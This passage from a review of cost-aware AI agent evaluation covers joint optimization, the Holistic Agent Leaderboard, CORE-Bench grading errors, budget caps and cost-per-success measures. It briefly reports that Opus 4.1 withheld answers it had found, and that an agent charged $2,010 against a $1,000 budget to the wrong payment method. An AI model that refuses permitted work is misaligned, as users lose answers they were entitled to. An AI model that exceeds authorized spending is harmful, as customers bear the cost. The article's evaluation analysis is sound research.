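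Huang and colleagues kept the structure fixed and searched only over models, with 23 to choose from for each step. A system with five steps has over six million possible assignments of models to steps. Testing a poor assignment on all 500 questions of a database task can cost about $12, so their search method, SCOPE, drops an assignment as soon as the results show that it almost certainly falls short of the required accuracy or can't beat the cheapest one found so far. With search budgets of $2 to $30, SCOPE found assignments that cost 2% to 5% as much as using GPT-5.2 for every step, with competitive accuracy on new questions.

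Huang and colleagues estimate that filling in the missing entries of a table with a million rows would cost about $180,000 using only GPT-5.2. At 2% to 5% of that, the bill would be $3,600 to $9,000. This is about as favourable a case as joint optimization could have, because the same simple operation repeats a million times and the starting point is the most expensive model on the list.

Testing each model separately would be cheaper than testing whole systems, but it is unreliable because one step's output is the next step's input. Huang and colleagues note that a better model in one step does not always improve the final result. Xie and colleagues therefore also test complete assignments of models to roles. They had results for every assignment in their data, so they could check how much of the true frontier a partial search finds. On HotPotQA, with ten models for each of two roles, their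 search found 58% of the assignments on the frontier for a tenth of the cost of testing everything, and 74% for three tenths. Almost everything it recommended was on the frontier. On new questions from two other tasks, its recommendations missed a third of the frontier assignments but still covered at least 99.93% of the frontier's area, so the missing ones would have added little.

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) is the search closest to the original proposal. It builds the workflow itself step by step, with five goals: accuracy, low token use, few calls in sequence, stable results across repeated runs, and stable results across rewordings of the question. Earlier systems usually combine their goals into one weighted score, so they have to search again for a user with different priorities. MoFlow keeps every workflow it finds unless another is at least as good on all five goals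 and better on at least one, so users with different priorities can choose from the results of a single search.

MoFlow's workflows for SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software issues, ranged from a single repair step that used 25,000 tokens to a four-step procedure with branching, voting and repeated repair that used 194,000. Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other systems on six benchmarks, rerunning each of the other systems for every set of priorities tested. On accuracy and cost alone, MoFlow matched or extended the other systems' combined frontier on five of the six benchmarks. On hard mathematics problems, another system produced the most accurate workflow, but at about ten times the cost.

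MoFlow's lead was small on SWE-Bench Lite, where the tasks are most like an agent's work. Its hypervolume for all five goals was 7.54, against 7.30 for EvoMAS, the best rival. On a set of short programming problems it was 34.9 against 27.7, and on two other benchmarks MoFlow fell just behind the best rival. There is good evidence that joint optimization works for pipelines that answer questions or process data, but much less that it works for agents on long tasks.

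MoFlow also shows how much a search can overfit. It designed its workflows on only 10 to 20 problems per benchmark. On new problems, the hypervolume fell by about a third for SWE-Bench Lite and for a mathematics competition, and by 7% to 14% on three other benchmarks. Because hypervolume multiplies five measures together, a decline of only 8% on each would reduce it by about a third.

### A norm for everyone or an option for developers?

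Kapoor and colleagues wrote that agent evaluations "must be cost-controlled", but only that jointly optimizing accuracy and cost "can yield better agent designs". The later experiments don't justify requiring joint optimization, mainly because the value of searching for a better design depends on how often someone will use the resulting agent.

For a company that answers a million questions, the jointly optimized GPT-3.5 design would have saved about $2,000 on a search that cost less than $3. But a researcher testing an idea may run an agent only a few hundred times before discarding it. The HotPotQA experiment ran each finished design 1,000 times, which is too few to repay the search against DSPy's basic method. More ambitious searches need more runs to break even. MoFlow's search used 597 million tokens on SWE-Bench Lite, about as many as its finished workflows would use on 5,800 issues.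 If the search halved the tokens needed per issue, it would break even only after 5,800 issues, more than eleven times the number in SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues cut the cost of a search by about 98% by reusing records of earlier searches, which someone must first pay to run.

A design that is cheap on a benchmark may also be the wrong one in use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, which tests models on questions about whole novels. GPT-4 was about 68% accurate whether it was given the full text or only a few retrieved passages, and retrieval cost roughly half as much. But the benchmark asks all the questions about a novel at once. Readers would ask them one at a time, and a model given the full text would have to process it again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that retrieval would then be more than 20 times cheaper. A developer who optimized for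 the benchmark would badly underestimate the advantage of retrieval.

They use the example to separate model evaluation from downstream evaluation, which is testing meant to help someone choose a system for a particular use. Joint optimization belongs in downstream evaluation because the best compromise between accuracy and cost depends on the user's tasks, volume and tolerance for mistakes. Researchers who want to find out whether a new method works at all don't need to make it cheap first, and requiring this could discourage work on expensive methods that reveal new abilities.

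*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proposes a framework called CLEAR and holds that companies need to optimize agents for cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability together. Companies care about all five, but adding goals makes a frontier less useful for choosing a design. Unless two designs tie, adding a goal never removes a design from the frontier, and it often adds some, because a design that is less accurate and more expensive than another may be faster. With five goals, a company could end up with many undominated designs and would still have to decide which goals matter most.

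Two narrower rules are easier to defend. Anyone who publishes an optimized design should report the cost of the search, because readers need it to work out the break-even point. Anyone who claims that a new agent is more efficient than a rival should give the rival a comparable search, as Lu and colleagues did. Otherwise the new agent may look more efficient only because its prompts were tuned for cost and the rival's weren't.

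Developers can also pursue both goals without an automatic optimizer. Conn, working alone, revised a coding agent's instructions by hand and tested each version on a small fixed set of tasks. The 13 evaluations cost a total of $27.86. The version he adopted cost $1.75 per pass through the tasks, down from $4.18 at the start, a statistically significant drop of 58%. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but this could have been chance, and Conn does not claim that the gains would carry over to other tasks. His tool reports the score and cost of every version and lets the developer decide whether a higher score, a lower cost or both would justify a change.

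## What did the Holistic Agent Leaderboard find when it measured cost?

The HumanEval and HotPotQA experiments each covered one kind of task and a handful of models. The Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers a much wider range of tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe how it works and report its first large study in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They released the study in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

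### How the leaderboard works

The group chose nine benchmarks and nine models. Only two of the benchmarks had existing results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold, so readers could not use most published scores to tell which model was better. HAL addresses this with a common harness, the program that runs the evaluation. The harness is separate from the scaffold, which is part of the agent.

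An agent's developer supplies one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness copies the task's files into an isolated environment, starts the agent there, collects the answer and scores it by the benchmark's rules. The agent's code and the benchmark's code stay separate, so the same agent can attempt several benchmarks. Other software translates between the model providers' interfaces, so an evaluator can change the model without rewriting the scaffold.

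A logging tool called Weave records every model call and labels it with its task. An accounting program then calculates the cost from a table of prices. A run can't start until the table has a price for the model, so nobody can add an agent to the leaderboard without its cost.

Each task can run on its own rented cloud machine, with hundreds running in parallel, so an evaluation that would take weeks on one machine finishes in hours.

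### The 2025 study

The nine models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Kapoor and colleagues tested three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made twelve configurations. They used two scaffolds on three of the benchmarks. The study took 21,730 rollouts and cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Average cost of a run | Cost per task |
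|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 102 | $13 | $0.13 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 50 | $49 | $0.98 |
| USACO | Programming contest problems | 307 | $79 | $0.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | $109 | $2.42 |
| AssistantBench | Research on the web | 33 | $120 | $3.64 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $203 | $3.12 |
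| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Real software issues | 50 | $326 | $6.52 |
| GAIA | Questions that need search and reasoning | 165 | $368 | $2.23 |
| Online Mind2Web | Tasks on live websites | 300 | $452 | $1.51 |

Most agents attempted each task only once, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The study is therefore less precise than its number of rollouts suggests. It can show broad patterns across many agents, but it is much weaker evidence that one agent is better than another.

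Some scores have since changed a lot. In the paper, o4-mini with low reasoning effort solved 30.9% of the USACO problems. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website now lists it at 53.1% with the same scaffold. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 22 points on 307 problems, so something about the setup probably changed. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 54% to 68% and its cost fell from $1,790 to $1,351.

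### Did the expensive models do better?

Kapoor and colleagues report that the most expensive model run was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, where Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 51%, at a cost of $412. But with more reasoning, the same model cost $510 and scored 42%, so the most expensive run was not on the frontier of any benchmark.

The result is good evidence that a higher price does not always buy a better agent. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper agent did at least as well as one using the most expensive model. The differences were sometimes very large, as on AssistantBench, where OpenAI's o3 scored 39% for $15 and Opus 4.1 scored 7% for $385.

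It is weaker evidence about Opus 4.1 itself. Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, and Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information. On GAIA, the model's results varied widely between scaffolds. In the paper's main comparison, which used the Open Deep Research scaffold, Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort scored 25% for $1,474. The website now lists the same model at 69% for $562 in the group's own general-purpose scaffold, the third-highest score on that benchmark.

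On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest of the nine, was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini with low reasoning effort for four each, and DeepSeek R1 for none.

A simple calculation helps to interpret "fewer than a third". Suppose twelve agents had accuracies unrelated to their costs. If they stand in line from the cheapest to the most expensive, the *k*th agent is on the frontier only if it is the most accurate of the first *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

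1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12 ≈ 3.1

or about a quarter of the twelve. The stricter frontier that Kapoor and colleagues draw, which allows for mixing two agents, would include fewer. If accuracy always rose with cost, all twelve would be on the ordinary frontier. The study's result is much closer to the first case, so the price of these agents told a buyer very little about their accuracy.

This doesn't mean that two thirds of the models were useless, because on a benchmark of 50 tasks, one or two lucky or unlucky attempts can move an agent on or off the frontier. Being on the frontier also doesn't always make an agent a good choice. The cheapest agent is on the ordinary frontier however little it achieves, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for SciCode after solving one of 65 problems.

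### Did more reasoning help?

The finding that drew the most attention was that more reasoning often failed to improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared 36 pairs of runs that differed only in how much the model could reason. In their tables, the run with more reasoning was less accurate in 17 pairs, equally accurate in four and more accurate in 15. Their summary overstates this as more reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs".

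By Srinivasan and Menzies's rule, a difference of fewer than six tasks can't be statistically significant, which rules out 27 of these 36 changes. Six of the remaining nine were gains. The largest loss was on TAU-bench Airline, where Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32%. The largest gain was on USACO, where o4-mini rose from 31% to 58%, though the gain would be only 12 points with the scores now on the website.

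The comparison is also a poor test of whether spending more helps. In 14 of the 36 pairs, the run with more reasoning cost less, possibly because an agent that thinks longer at each step sometimes needs fewer steps. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean, so it's unclear whether "high" involved a similar increase for o4-mini.

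The study therefore gives evaluators a reason to test different levels of reasoning effort instead of assuming that the highest is best. Reasoning may still help agents. On six of the nine benchmarks, the agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, although this could be because the better models also happened to use more.

### The model or the scaffold?

On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42.3% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold completed 40.0% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues use this ninefold difference in cost to show how much the scaffold matters, but the two agents also run on different models. The results for GPT-5 with Browser-Use and Claude Sonnet 4 with SeeAct help separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

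| | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

Moving from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 4.3 for GPT-5 and by 6.4 for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 cost only 1.4 times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct and 2.1 times as much in Browser-Use. The scaffold therefore accounted for most of the difference in cost, as Kapoor and colleagues say. Each model wrote more than three times as many tokens in Browser-Use as in SeeAct.

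A gap in cost this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with single runs. DeepSeek R1 is one of the few agents with two runs on the leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, and its runs cost about $35 and $128, still less than a fourfold difference. The gap in accuracy is only seven tasks out of 300, so a second run could easily reverse it.

Two scaffolds are also too few to show which kind of scaffold suits which model. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct. But in their results GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 36% in Browser-Use and 30% in SeeAct.

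SciCode is a more extreme case and resembles the HumanEval results for simple strategies. With a scaffold that did little more than ask for a solution, o4-mini at low reasoning effort solved six of the 65 problems for $1.74. With tools for running code and searching Wikipedia, o3 also solved six, for $111, and Opus 4.1 solved five, for $625. The one-problem difference in accuracy is not meaningful, but the most expensive run cost about 360 times as much as the cheapest.

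Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds designed for a single benchmark with their general-purpose scaffold. The general-purpose one cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons. The specialized ones were more accurate with nine of twelve configurations on CORE-Bench Hard and eleven of twelve on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but on GAIA the general-purpose one did better with six of nine configurations. The value of a specialized scaffold seems to depend on how good that particular scaffold is.

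### What the cost figures leave out

HAL has no reliable figures for how long agents take. When hundreds of tasks run at once, they share the providers' limited capacity, and an agent may lose time waiting to make its next call. Running tasks one after another would give better timings, but an evaluation would again take weeks instead of hours. Kapoor and colleagues plan to time a small sample this way. Until then, a customer service company could use the leaderboard to compare agents' costs but not their speeds.

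Some of the dollar figures are too high. The SWE-agent scaffold caches text to save money, but the study calculated costs at full price for every token. Srinivasan and Menzies's recalculation suggests that errors in the published costs were rarely large, though a few were extremely large.

The figures also omit the cost of mistakes. An agent that gives up and one that does damage both score zero on a task. In one airline task, Opus 4.1 had to stay within a customer's budget of $1,000 and instead charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. Such a failure would cost an airline far more than the tokens.

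The most conspicuous gap is that Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, wasn't tested on Online Mind2Web, the benchmark with the largest bills. The group estimated that testing it there would cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire study, and used Sonnet 4 instead. The estimate probably covers four runs, with two scaffolds and two levels of reasoning. Sonnet 4's four runs cost $3,760, and Opus 4.1 cost five times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would have cost $18,800. Nobody knows whether Opus 4.1 would have had the best score there, so the finding about expensive models rests on eight benchmarks.

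### The CORE-Bench episode

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, the group tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in CORE-Agent, the scaffold designed for this benchmark. Opus 4.5 scored 42% for $169. Anthropic's smaller model, Sonnet 4.5, had scored 44% for $92, so Opus 4.5 looked like poor value.

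A week later the result was very different, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the group, had run the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and found it did far better. The group spent three days checking his results and confirmed them. The table compares the two scaffolds, using each model's best result in CORE-Agent.

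| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42%, $169 | 78%, $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44%, $92 | 62%, $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33%, $100 | 47%, $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51%, $412 | 42%, $332 |

Changing the scaffold nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score and halved its cost. Carlini had also noticed that the benchmark marked some correct answers wrong. Its developers had run each paper's code three times by hand to see how much the results varied. Where all three runs gave the same number, the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The group accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and dropped another task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and the group declared the benchmark solved.

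The grading errors had gone unnoticed because few earlier agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. When the benchmark was new, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks.

Kapoor is unsure why the scaffold made so much difference. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.1, the one model that did worse in Claude Code, solved only four fewer tasks, which could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance, even from single runs.

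The episode weakens any conclusion about a model's value for money based on one scaffold. According to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*, Opus 4.5 is now on the frontier for CORE-Bench Hard. Its new result also pushed off Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the 2025 study, which had been on the frontier for no other benchmark.

It also creates a problem for the leaderboard's method. HAL used common scaffolds so that differences in score would reflect the models. This works only if a scaffold suits every model about equally well, and Kapoor concedes that this may no longer be true. If evaluators instead run each model in its developer's own scaffold, they will come closer to its best performance but won't be able to tell how much of that performance comes from the model. This may not matter to a buyer, who can purchase the model and scaffold together, but a researcher comparing models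 would have to pay to test each one in several scaffolds.

### Who can keep a leaderboard like this going?

In its 2025 paper, the HAL team promised to maintain the leaderboard for the next two years, with new benchmarks and updated models. A notice on the website now says the team has paused adding models to concentrate on measuring reliability. The website lists 26,597 rollouts, about 4,900 more than the paper. The newest models in its CORE-Bench table date from November 2025, so anyone choosing an agent in December 2026 won't find current models there.

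Part of the difficulty is cost. At the study's average costs, running one more model configuration once on every benchmark and scaffold would cost about $2,600. Running it five times, enough to estimate the uncertainty roughly, would cost $13,000. The two configurations of Opus 4.1 were far more expensive. Together they cost about $12,000 for single runs on eight benchmarks, or 30% of the study's total. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its largest customers, so the group would have needed special permission to run them quickly.

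These are large sums for a university group, though not for an AI company, and the labour may be harder to sustain. Before the common harness existed, setting up one benchmark could take a week of someone's time. Once it was built, providers kept changing their services. OpenAI removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so those scaffolds stopped working with its new models. Another company replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the change were not comparable. A bug in the logging tool took months to fix. Some agents that exceeded a provider's request limit failed without reporting an error, and the harness counted those tasks as wrong answers.

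Checking the results takes time too. The group spent about $1,000 testing agents on TAU-bench Airline with the scaffold from the benchmark's official code. An automated search of the logs later showed that the scaffold's examples included tasks from the test itself. The group had to discard all of those results, which a leaderboard that collected only scores and costs would have published.

The group's newer *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on only two benchmarks but measures twelve aspects of their behaviour, including whether they give consistent results across runs. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, which were too expensive for the 2025 study. In *New paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, the group also announces plans for a regular reliability index. It has in effect given up breadth for precision, which is reasonable but leaves the cost comparisons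 out of date.

Companies can keep up more easily. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard already lists costs for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Model developers have even more money, and the CORE-Bench episode suggests that they also have the best scaffolds for their own models. But they have an obvious interest in the results, which is why *About HAL* presents HAL as a third party. HAL isn't fully independent either, since Princeton University acknowledges free use of models from OpenAI and Google, two of the companies HAL ranks. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a leaderboard that depends on free access could struggle to test a company's models if the company stopped providing it.

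A standard that depends on one academic group rerunning every agent is therefore unlikely to last. The companies that release models already run these evaluations and could publish the scaffold, token counts and logs with each score at little extra expense. Outsiders could then rerun a sample and look for errors in the rest, much as Carlini did with CORE-Bench. Kapoor already asks companies to disclose their scaffolds, and HAL's harness collects token counts automatically.

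## How do benchmarks build cost into their results?

An agent that can keep working will often solve more tasks if it is allowed to spend more on each one. A full account of its performance is therefore a score–cost curve, which plots its score against what it spends. HAL measured only one or two points on each curve, one for each level of reasoning effort. Other leaderboards and benchmarks publish different parts of the curve, and which part they publish can change how agents rank.

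### Four ways to read a score–cost curve

Suppose a benchmark tests two invented agents at four levels of spending.

| Spent per task | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 20% |
| $1 | 60% | 50% |
| $10 | 62% | 75% |
| $100 | 62% | 85% |

**Score at fixed spending.** Evaluators pick a spending amount and report each agent's score at that amount. P leads by ten points at $1, and Q leads by 13 at $10. The choice of amount would hardly matter if both agents' scores stayed flat as spending increased, but when scores keep rising, there is no natural amount to pick. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown is among those who have criticized such scores. Evaluators sometimes choose a low amount deliberately, because at a higher one every agent would solve nearly everything, leaving too little difference between their scores to compare them.

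To **score at the plateau**, evaluators raise spending until more money brings almost no improvement, then report the score. This method rewards ability regardless of cost. P levels off at 62%, but Q is still improving at $100, so its plateau is unknown. A score can also fall at the highest spending levels. Claude Opus 5 did worse at its highest effort setting on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalizes unnecessary changes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, the benchmark's developer had expected this, because at high effort the model tends to rewrite code that was fine. In one task, it changed a single character at the lowest setting and reworked 34 surrounding lines at a higher one.

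A benchmark can report how much an agent must spend to reach a fixed score. To solve 60% of the tasks, P needs $1 and Q needs between $1 and $10. This measure rewards efficiency and suits anyone who wants to track how fast an ability is getting cheaper. But it gives no figure for P at 75%, because P can't reach that score at any price. A comparison at 60% also shows no progress if a new model reaches that score for the same money as its predecessor but can go on to reach 85%.

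**Score adjusted for spending.** If a solved task is worth *v* dollars to the user, the adjusted score is the highest value of

*s*(*x*) − *x*/*v*

where *s*(*x*) is the agent's score when it spends *x* per task. This is the weighted score from joint optimization, with *λ* equal to 1/*v*. When a solution is worth $5, both agents do best at $1, and P wins by 40% to 30%. When it is worth $100, Q does best at $10 and wins by 65% to 59%. The measure lets each agent work at its own best level of spending, but a leaderboard would have to choose *v* on behalf of readers who value solutions very differently.

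A publisher who shows the whole curve lets readers work out any of the four, but has to pay for the extra runs. In the example, running all four levels costs $111.10 per task for each agent, and the $100 level accounts for 90% of that.

### Cost beside the score

The simplest practice is to leave the ranking alone and print the cost next to it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks them by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks that range from command-line work to exam questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* also gives each model's cost per task:

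cost per task = sum over the benchmarks of (weight × token charges ÷ number of tasks)

The token charges cover new input, cache writes, cache reads, reasoning and the final answer, each at its own price. The site also plots the index against this cost and draws the Pareto frontier.

Artificial Analysis tests each effort setting separately, so readers can see how much the last few points of a score cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at maximum effort for $3.76 per task and 65 at the next setting down for $2.72, so the last point raised the cost by 38%. The choice of setting matters even more for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists $1.42 and 3.6 minutes per task at low effort, and $6.24 and 22.2 minutes at maximum.

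An average over ten benchmarks may not reflect anyone's actual work, though. If half the weight went to questions that cost two cents and half to office tasks that cost $6, the average would be $3.01, far from either. The index also changes. Artificial Analysis released two new versions in the first week of September 2026, and the second replaced one benchmark and updated another. OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra 61.2 on an earlier version, and Artificial Analysis now lists it at 57. Because the tasks differ between versions, neither scores nor costs per task are comparable across them.

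Agent Arena measures cost in real use instead of on a fixed set of tasks. Its operator, Arena, analysed more than 1.7 million sessions in which people used agents for their own work, and divided the sessions into tasks. One task might be arranging sheet music for the violin over four exchanges with the user. The leaderboard lists cost and output tokens per task, and a separate view plots cost against Arena's measure of quality.

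Later tasks in a real session cost more because the agent's history grows. People also stay longer with models they like, which would make the best models look expensive. Fixed benchmarks avoid this problem, but Arena uses real sessions, so it counts at most the first three tasks of each. This is fair to popular models, but it leaves out much of the cost of long sessions, so a model that handles a long history cheaply gets little credit for it.

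Fixed benchmarks probably understate costs for a similar reason. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares records of real work in Claude Code and Codex with runs on four benchmarks and finds that the benchmark runs often have far fewer steps and tokens. It calls for a benchmark designed to measure cost, in which an agent would face a continuous stream of tasks.

Because tasks vary in size, Arena lets readers choose whether to plot the 25th percentile, median, or 95th percentile of a model's cost per task. A typical short task is a single illustration, while a long one might be several hours of work on a mobile app. A model can be on the frontier for illustrations and well off it for apps, and a single average would not show this difference.

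### Plots and caps

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, makes cost more prominent. It publishes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to show whether AI can adapt to something new. In the third version, agents have to work out how to play unfamiliar games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* opens with a plot of score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different levels of reasoning. ARC Prize justifies this by treating efficiency as part of intelligence. Kapoor and colleagues measured cost for a different reason, to separate good designs from heavy spending. On ARC Prize's view, cost would belong in the result even if every agent had the same design.

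ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* also caps spending at $10,000 per run on the tasks it uses to rank leading models, and the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that. The cap excludes results such as the highest score by OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI in 2024. ARC Prize runs each model once and calculates the cost from public token prices, so a model sold at a loss will look more efficient than it is.

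Outside developers who want ARC Prize to verify their open-source systems are also limited to spending $10,000, and the run must finish within 12 hours. A separate competition on the website Kaggle allows only $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The same developer might build quite different systems for the two limits.

Neither limit covers training, which the policy leaves uncapped, so a developer can spend millions beforehand to save a few cents per task when the system runs. This suits buyers, who pay only for use. It fits less well with the idea that efficiency is a sign of intelligence, because expensive training can make a system cheap to run.

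ARC Prize's policy also addresses the problem HAL had with CORE-Bench, where a change of scaffold nearly doubled a model's score. The policy allows results from two scaffolds, a minimal one that works the same way for every company's models and one that uses the company's own features for managing long histories. ARC Prize labels the two sets of results and keeps them separate.

A cap can also apply to each task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used such caps to compare agents on offensive and defensive security work. The offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. In the defensive test, agents searched a company's logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks. Most agents could spend up to $2.10 on each attempt. The software stopped any agent that exceeded its cap and counted the attempt as a failure.

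Because the software recorded spending throughout, the researchers could work out what each agent would have scored under a lower cap. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% of the hacking challenges within $2.10 but only 76.1% within $0.80. In the log investigation, doubling its cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Agents did well at defence by choosing their searches carefully, and DeepSeek made over 100 tool calls but still scored lower than agents that made about 20. A cap that changes the result on one benchmark may therefore have almost no effect on another.

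Tools can also cost more than tokens. Kassianik and colleagues included the price of outside services, such as $1.29 for the ownership history of an internet domain. They argue that security benchmarks should measure "economic efficiency and operational fit alongside task success", since a company's security team pays for every search. Most tests of hacking ability, by contrast, allow generous spending to find out the most a model can do.

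A cap on each task and a cap on the whole run encourage different spending. Under a whole-run cap, an agent could save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones. Under a cap of $2.10 per task, it can't carry over what it saves. A whole-run cap is closer to the situation of a user with a monthly budget, but a per-task cap is easier to administer because tasks can run in parallel without sharing a budget.

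### Does the agent know its budget?

The agents in the security study were not told how much they could spend. DeepSeek had reached 76.1% by the time it had spent $0.80 on each attempt. If it had been told to stay within that amount, it might have planned differently, for example by trying a quicker approach or submitting an answer sooner.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows agents how much of their budget remains. On difficult web research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker kept trying direct searches until its budget ran out, then gave a wrong answer. With the tracker, it chose different strategies depending on how much budget was left. The paper reports better results with fewer resources across several models and benchmarks.

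Some newer benchmarks therefore show the agent its budget. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives a model several problems to solve within one shared budget. In the version with tools, the scaffold shows the total number of actions allowed and keeps a running count of those used and left. Only problem-solving actions count, so moving files does not use up the budget. When the budget runs out, the scaffold blocks further work but still lets the agent submit its answers. This prevents the agent from losing a finished solution it had not yet submitted, which can happen when the cap is hidden.

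The test rewards agents that know when to give up on one problem and move to the next, and *R³-Bench* reports that models struggle with this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same weakness by asking agents at each step to estimate how much more they would need and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. The five leading agents tested were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks they would probably fail. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed rollouts. Agents' skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with their skill at estimating (about 0.35).

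That loose connection is also a drawback, because a score under a known budget combines the ability to solve the tasks with the ability to manage money. An agent that could solve the tasks can still do badly because it manages money poorly. This hardly matters to a buyer, since an agent that wastes its budget is worse value whatever the reason. But a researcher studying the model's mathematical ability would want to measure the two separately.

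A score–cost curve also takes more runs to produce when agents know their budgets. Kassianik and colleagues hid the caps from their agents, so they could read the results for every lower cap off a single set of runs. An agent that knows its budget may behave differently at each level, so evaluators have to run it again for each one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives agents their total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every turn. Its main test used 168 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, with four rollouts per task, so each budget level took 672 rollouts.

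### What does one success cost?

Some evaluators combine score and cost into a price for one correct result. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a model *m* and a problem *p* as

*v*(*m*, *p*) = *C*(*m*, *p*) / *R*(*m*, *p*)

where *C* is the average cost of one attempt and *R* is its chance of success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 25% of the time, the cost-of-pass is $8. The formula follows from the average number of attempts needed, *N*. There is always one attempt, and with probability 1 − *R* the user is back at the start, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *R*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*R*, or four attempts at $2.

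If the model never succeeds, *R* is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite, however cheap the attempts are. This is reasonable for one problem, but a single unsolved problem also makes the average for a whole benchmark infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by using the cheaper of the model and a human expert for each problem, so an unsolved problem costs whatever the expert would charge. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini available and $14.01 with GPT-4o, a model without the same training in reasoning.

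Dividing a benchmark's total cost by the number of tasks solved also gives a finite figure, but it can mislead. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt, always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The calculation gives $2 per solved task, but the cost-of-pass is $1 for half the tasks and infinite for the other half. If an expert charges $20 for each task the model can't solve, the average across all tasks is $10.50.

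The formula also assumes that the user can recognize a correct answer for free. If checking each attempt costs *k*, the cost of a success becomes (*C* + *k*)/*R*. An agent that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $1, lower than the $1.50 for an agent that always succeeds at $1.50 per attempt. If each check costs 50 cents, the unreliable agent costs $51 per success and the reliable one $2. Cost-of-pass is therefore most useful for work that a computer can check, such as code with thorough tests.

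Hacking often meets that condition, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked. Irregular, a company that tests models for such abilities, proposes a similar measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one example from its *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model broke a badly used encryption scheme in only 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, or $224 per success. A second challenge, moving through a network, had a success rate of 4.16% and cost $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, though both success rates look like failure on an ordinary benchmark.

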